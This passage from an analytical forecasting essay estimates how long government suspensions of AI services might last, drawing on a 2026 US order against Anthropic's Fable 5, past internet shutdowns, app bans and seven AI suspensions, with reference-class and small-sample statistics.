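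Anton Leicht predicted in June that the order would "likely go down in flames eventually" because its legal basis was weak and it would cause economic harm and provoke opposition at home. The order did end early, but no court struck it down, and the opposition had little visible effect on the terms.

### Why this was an easy model to suspend

Fable had been available for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it. Anthropic was still offering it at no extra cost on several paid plans, in a trial due to end on 22 June. Users liked it, and some companies had already built it into automated work, but they had not had time to reorganise their businesses around it. The 49 signatures are therefore weak evidence of how people would react to losing a model they had used for a year.

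Anthropic's other models also stayed online, so most customers probably had a worse service rather than none. A customer could often switch to Opus 4.8 without changing supplier. FutureSearch raised its central forecast for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because the tool ran on models that the order did not affect. Switching models was evidently not good enough for Legion, which said its platform depended on Fable.

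Anthropic complied immediately, so the government never had to enforce its order by fining the company, seizing equipment or persuading a judge to act. The case therefore supports the off-switch argument only by showing that officials can get a cooperative American company to turn a model off. It provides little evidence of what they would do if a company refused.

The government was also divided. Hegseth welcomed the shutdown, while Axios's sources credited Lutnick and Bessent with helping to settle the dispute. A more united government might have held out longer or demanded more.

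### What changed afterwards

The order made the voluntary US system for reviewing AI models look less voluntary. The executive order of 2 June had explicitly rejected mandatory licensing. At the July hearing, a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. He replied that companies now knew the government had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models". He expected more rules on releasing advanced models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

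OpenAI soon came under the same kind of oversight. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, the government allowed OpenAI to start a limited preview of GPT-5.6. The company argued that this government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. Like Anthropic, it wanted a settled procedure instead of model-by-model decisions. FutureSearch gave a 12 per cent chance that another leading American company would receive a comparable order by the end of 2026.

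Abroad, the order strengthened the case for alternatives to American AI. Macron promised more money for France's AI industry. The French AI and Digital Council called for more computing power in Europe, efforts to attract foreign engineers and better research on advanced models. These measures would take years, and some of Europe's plans to reduce its dependence on American technology predated the order.

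Companies that use AI could prepare more quickly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised clients to find every tool that might call a restricted model, including software that automatically adopts the newest version. It also advised them to check which foreign employees could use those tools and to keep records of any replacement. The firm warned that a backup model might keep a business running, but the company would still have to check that its contracts and data rules allowed the switch.

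## How far shutdowns can predict the fate of an AI suspension

The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 is only one case, so it is a poor basis for predicting the next suspension. Forecasters usually start from a larger set of similar cases, but here it is hard to decide which cases are similar. Most internet shutdowns last a day or less, the best-known bans on single apps typically lasted months, and AI suspensions have typically lasted about three weeks.

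### How reference-class forecasting works

Reference-class forecasting predicts the outcome of a new case from the outcomes of similar ones. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's example of a school textbook he was writing with colleagues in Israel in the 1970s. He asked each of them to write down how long it would take to submit the finished book to the education ministry, and every estimate fell between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked a curriculum expert in the group, whose own estimate had been just as optimistic, how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years.

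Collins's *The outside view* takes the steps of the method from a 2003 article by Dan Lovallo and Kahneman. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past cases, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and then judges where the new case falls in it. The record need not be very good to be useful. Kahneman admitted in McKinsey Quarterly that the expert's survey was informal and fell short of scientific standards, but it was far more accurate than the team's guesses.

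The weak point is the first step, choosing a reference class. *Multitudinous outside views*, an online essay on forecasting, objects that a forecaster needs some prior idea of similarity to choose a class, so the choice still depends on personal judgement. Kahneman advised trying several classes. If they give roughly the same estimate, it is probably sound, but if they disagree, the forecaster needs to think more.

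For AI suspensions they disagree widely:

| Class | Number of cases | Median length | Share lasting more than 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shutdowns in the Pulse data, 2019 to 2025 | 916 | A day or less | 4.6% |
| Bans on one app in Nigeria, Brazil, India, the United States and Albania | 5 | 222 days | 80% |
| AI suspensions since 2023 | 7 | 22 days | 29% |

The class of all shutdowns is the largest but the least relevant, because it includes many shutdowns of a few hours during exams, which an order against a chatbot is unlikely to resemble. A forecaster who used only the service blocks still in force would get a median duration of more than 900 days from the same data, but that sample overrepresents long blocks.

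App bans are more similar to an AI suspension, but the five in the table were chosen because they are famous. The sample is so small that a few additions can change the result greatly. Adding the short multi-platform blocks in Mauritius, Nepal and South Sudan would lower the median duration from 222 days to about three weeks. New cases also keep appearing. On 16 November 2026, Iraq's communications regulator ordered a block on Telegram and gave the company 30 days to settle its legal status in the country, according to EconoTimes' *Iraq Orders Telegram Access Block With 30-Day Compliance Deadline* (2026).

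### An estimate from seven AI suspensions

The AI class consists of the Fable 5 order, Italy's measures against ChatGPT and DeepSeek, South Korea's against DeepSeek, and the three blocks on Grok in Southeast Asia. In order of length, in days, they are:

5, 12, 19, 22, 28, 72, at least 395

The last figure is for Italy's restriction on DeepSeek, which was still in force in March 2026, so its 395 days are a minimum. The six finished cases average 26 days. Including DeepSeek raises the average to 79 days, and that average will keep rising until the restriction ends. The median is the better summary because it stays at 22 days however long the restriction lasts.

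Seven cases leave a lot of room for error. Suppose that AI suspensions have some true median length, so that each new one is equally likely to be shorter or longer than it. The true median could be below 12 days only if at most one of the seven cases had fallen below it. The chance of that is the same as the chance of getting at most one head in seven coin tosses:

(1 + 7) / 2⁷ = 8 / 128 = 6.25 per cent

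The same reasoning gives a 6.25 per cent chance of a sample in which the true median is above 72 days. The range from 12 to 72 days is therefore an 87.5 per cent confidence interval for the median.

This calculation assumes that the seven cases are independent, which they are not. Malaysia restricted Grok one day after Indonesia did, over the same scandal. Ordinary shutdowns may also spread between neighbours. Mitchell reports that a country with no earlier shutdown had a 9.5 per cent chance of imposing its first if a land neighbour had imposed one in the previous year, compared with about 1 per cent otherwise. This does not prove that countries copy each other, since neighbours often share a crisis.

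If the three Grok blocks count as one case of 12 days, five cases remain and the median rises to 28 days. The confidence interval for the true median, at about 94 per cent, then runs from 12 days to an unknown upper limit of at least 395 days. The pool also leaves out lesser-known services, such as the companion app Replika in Italy. If orders against obscure services tend to last longer because few people object, both medians are too low.

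The record of AI suspensions therefore supports a forecast only about as precise as "a few weeks, but possibly much longer." Those suspensions were also small or partial. The last step of the method is to place a new order within the distribution, which depends on how that order would differ from past ones.

### Voters, purposes and substitutes

Most nationwide blackouts come from governments that have little to fear from voters. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) studied 219 national shutdowns between 2018 and 2021, counting only those that disconnected users completely. Lantern, a collection of findings from censorship research, reports the paper's results on democracy. On an index from 0 to 1, countries with shutdowns had a median score of 0.151, and none scored above 0.481. The median was 0.465 for countries with neither shutdowns nor large accidental outages.

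All seven AI suspensions took place in countries with competitive elections. Ministers who face voters have more reason to drop an unpopular order, so an AI suspension should be shorter than a shutdown that annoys the same number of people. But electoral pressure has had little chance to shorten a suspension so far. ChatGPT had reached about 3 per cent of Italians when Italy suspended it, and Fable 5 was three days old when it was suspended. An order against a chatbot that a large share of voters use every week would be the first real test of this prediction.

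An AI suspension is probably more likely to last than an internet shutdown because its purpose is different. According to Lantern, Bischof and colleagues found that a shutdown was 16 times as likely on a day with an election, nine times as likely with a protest and roughly 300 times as likely with a coup. Shutdowns like these tend to end once officials have declared a winner or the crowds have gone home. An order against a dangerous model ends when someone fixes the danger or officials stop worrying about it, which could take a week or never happen.

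Officials can also defend an order more easily if they present it as protecting people. Steptoe notes that one Democratic senator, Mark Kelly of Arizona, said during the Fable 5 suspension that he agreed with the Republican administration, and that he found it "very concerning" how far the models could reach into the systems of banks and the federal government. Few opposition politicians would agree with a government that shut down the internet during a protest. An order meant to protect people can also end sooner if the company can remove the danger quickly, as xAI could by switching off image editing in the Philippines.

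China's government, which faces no competitive elections, has restricted AI services to protect their users. A rule that took effect on 15 July 2026 bans the services from manipulating users' feelings in ways that lead to bad decisions, and from aiming to replace social contact. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their AI companion apps to comply. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him.

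Users deleted the companies' other apps in protest, tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere and urged one another to phone the companies. Some suspected that the government's real aim was to raise the birth rate. The companions were still gone almost four weeks later, although ByteDance was steering people towards another app for AI characters. This was a permanent rule for a whole category of service, so it should not be counted among the suspensions. But it shows that users' strong attachment to a service is not enough to bring it back when they have no political means of demanding its return.

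An order against one AI service leaves its rivals running, whereas a blackout also cuts off the alternatives. The AI order should therefore last longer, because fewer people need it to end. Sweden's Government Offices, which employ ministry staff, offer a very mild example. On 26 October 2026 they blocked ChatGPT and Claude on work computers over information security. InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026) reports that staff could still use Microsoft's Copilot, and that some could reach the two blocked services through an approved internal platform. The Swedish tax agency had already imposed a similar block. An employer could keep such restrictions for years, since its staff lose little and can use what they like at home.

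### What one company's obedience changes

On the evening of 12 June, the developer Willison (2026) ran a script that repeatedly sent requests to Fable 5 to see when it would stop answering. His access ended at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. Russia, by contrast, needed years and new filtering equipment before it could block Telegram effectively.

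Such quick compliance makes a suspension more complete, but its effect on how long the suspension lasts is less clear. A government that acts through the provider avoids the accidental damage of a network block, like the failures of Russian banking apps in April 2026, and so has one less reason to lift the order. But it can also reverse the order easily, as when Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the Commerce Department lifted its controls. Officials who know they can restore a model within a day may be more willing both to suspend it and to end the suspension. If so, provider-side suspensions would become more common but not necessarily longer.

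The advantage also disappears if the regulator cannot enforce its orders against the provider. DeepSeek withdrew its app from Italian stores but rejected the regulator's authority, and its case is the only one of the seven that has not ended.

### How far businesses now depend on AI

When Italy suspended ChatGPT in 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that there were no reliable data on how far it had spread through the economy, and that losing it might have no systematic effect on productivity. Companies have since gone beyond chatbots and built AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, into their products and internal work. A suspension can therefore halt a company's processes as well as inconvenience its employees.

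The Italian studies probably understate what a suspension would cost today, partly because so many people could get around that ban. Bonabi and colleagues estimated that programmers' output fell by 8.7 per cent immediately after it began. They point out that this is an average over everyone in the sample, including anyone who still reached ChatGPT through a VPN. If a quarter of the programmers did so and lost nothing, the average loss among the rest was:

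8.7 / 0.75 = 11.6 per cent

The quarter is an invented figure. But after a provider-side suspension nobody could reach the model, so the whole loss would appear.

In June 2026 most large companies had not yet meaningfully built Fable 5 into their products, according to Forrester's *Total Recall*. Forrester warned that the next suspension might not come so soon after a launch.

Advice to companies suggests where a suspension would do damage. Gartner, another research firm, told clients to rank every affected process by how critical it was, how independently the AI acted and how easily someone could undo its actions. It also told them to choose approved alternatives themselves rather than rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to an older model, and to pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour. A replacement model may answer the same question adequately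 and still break an automated process designed around the original.

Customers may have little claim to compensation for a suspension. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that most contracts with AI providers broadly allow a suspension when regulations require it. If customers bear their own losses, the provider has somewhat less reason to settle, and large customers have more reason to lobby the government directly.

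The closest event to a sudden loss of several leading AI services was an accident. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had serious problems at once, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual. The companies identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The Slovenian magazine Monitor remarked in *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped. It reported that Claude's problems lasted from 15:23 to 18:16 Slovenian time and ChatGPT's from 16:43 to 18:55, an overlap of 93 minutes.

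People can put off most work for an afternoon, and everyone expected the services to return. The outage is therefore reassuring about brief interruptions, but we can learn very little from it about a suspension with no end date. As dependence on widely used services grows, future suspensions of them should become shorter, because the losses would reach politically influential firms unless the government exempted those firms.

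### Orders that governments never gave

Governments do not suspend services at random. If officials expect an order to fail, they may never issue it, and it will not appear in any dataset. Suppose that governments consider ten suspensions. Six are of popular services and would collapse after three days, while four are of little-used services and would last 60 days. The median of all ten is 3 days. Suppose also that officials foresee most of the failures and issue only one of the six orders against popular services, along with all four of the others. The record then contains:

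3, 60, 60, 60, 60

The record's median is 60 days. A prediction based on it for an order against a popular service would be off by a factor of 20.

Florida's case against OpenAI shows how officials can choose a narrower measure than a shutdown. On 28 September 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT, limit the chatbot's human-like features and stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party had approved. He did not ask the court to take ChatGPT offline for everyone. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) calls a statewide shutdown an extreme scenario, though OpenAI might withdraw some services from Florida if it lost. Uthmeier may have asked for less because he feared angering users, or because of the limits of consumer protection law.

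Successful threats are also missing from the record, because a company that makes the changes a regulator wants before any order is never suspended. An order against such a company would probably have been short, since the company was willing to settle. Both kinds of missing case suggest that the recorded suspensions lasted longer than a typical order would have.

### One new model

The record best covers a government order that makes a company withdraw its newest model but leaves the older ones online, because almost exactly this happened to Fable 5.

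Five of the seven AI suspensions ended within 30 days. With so few cases, a cautious way to turn this into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each outcome:

(5 + 1) / (7 + 2) ≈ 67 per cent

If the Grok blocks count as one case, three of the five cases ended within 30 days, and the rule gives 4/7, or 57 per cent. Around three in five is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the order ends within a month.

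The chance should be higher if the government has power over the company and the complaint concerns something the company can fix, as in the Fable 5 case. It should be much lower if officials object to the company's nationality, or to a dangerous ability that the company cannot remove without ruining the model. Customers' dependence on the model would matter only moderately, even if it had been on sale for a year, because most of them could switch to an older one from the same supplier. Negotiation is the most likely way for a suspension to end.

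### One company's whole service

An order that took every model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google offline in a large country would have only partial precedents. Italy suspended all of ChatGPT, but at a time when few people used it. Brazil's block on X and India's ban on TikTok affected far more people, but few companies ran their internal operations on either app.

The company would lose all its income from the country at once and would probably offer concessions sooner than one that had lost a single product. The government would also face more pressure, because businesses could no longer switch to an older model from the same supplier and would take longer to replace the service. Rival services would absorb much of the demand within days and would then benefit from a longer suspension, as Instagram did in India.

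The AI cases suggest that such an order would last a few weeks, while the five app bans suggest about seven months. Kahneman advises thinking harder when reference classes disagree, and the most useful question here is whether the company can satisfy the government at all. If it can, and both sides want a settlement, the suspension seems likely to last a few weeks to a few months. If the government objects to who owns the company, the Indian ban is the better guide, and the service might not come back. These are inferences from cases that each match the hypothetical order in only some respects, so they deserve much less confidence than the estimate for a single model.

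### All leading services at once

No government has ordered all the leading AI services to stop, so past internet shutdowns and AI restrictions offer only partial comparisons. The September outage was an accident that lasted hours. China's rule removed one category of app and left general chatbots alone. Nepal blocked 26 platforms at once and backed down after four days, but TikTok and Viber stayed online, and the country was already close to a revolt.

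Several conditions that made past AI suspensions easy to sustain would disappear. Users could not move to another leading service, and companies' backup models would be offline too, since the alternatives that Gartner named all came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Open-weight models would remain, along with any foreign services that the government could not block, but many firms would have no tested way to use them. Banks, hospitals and government departments would suffer losses, as would individual subscribers.

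Other factors would help keep the order in place. A government would be unlikely to suspend an AI service unless it believed the danger was extreme, and it might then accept losses that no regulator has accepted over privacy or indecent images. The public might accept them too if it could see the danger. Iran maintained its second blackout for 87 days despite losing tens of millions of dollars a day, though its government was fighting a war and did not have to win a competitive election afterwards.

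Both sets of forces would be stronger than in any AI suspension so far, and we can't tell from past cases which would prevail. The 22-day median shouldn't be applied here, because people could still use other chatbots in all seven cases behind it. Negotiations would also differ, since several competing companies would have to accept terms, and the first to return would take customers from the rest. A government under pressure could restore services one at a time, or reconnect essential users first, as Iran did with Internet Pro. The order might therefore gradually become a permit system, with no clear end date.
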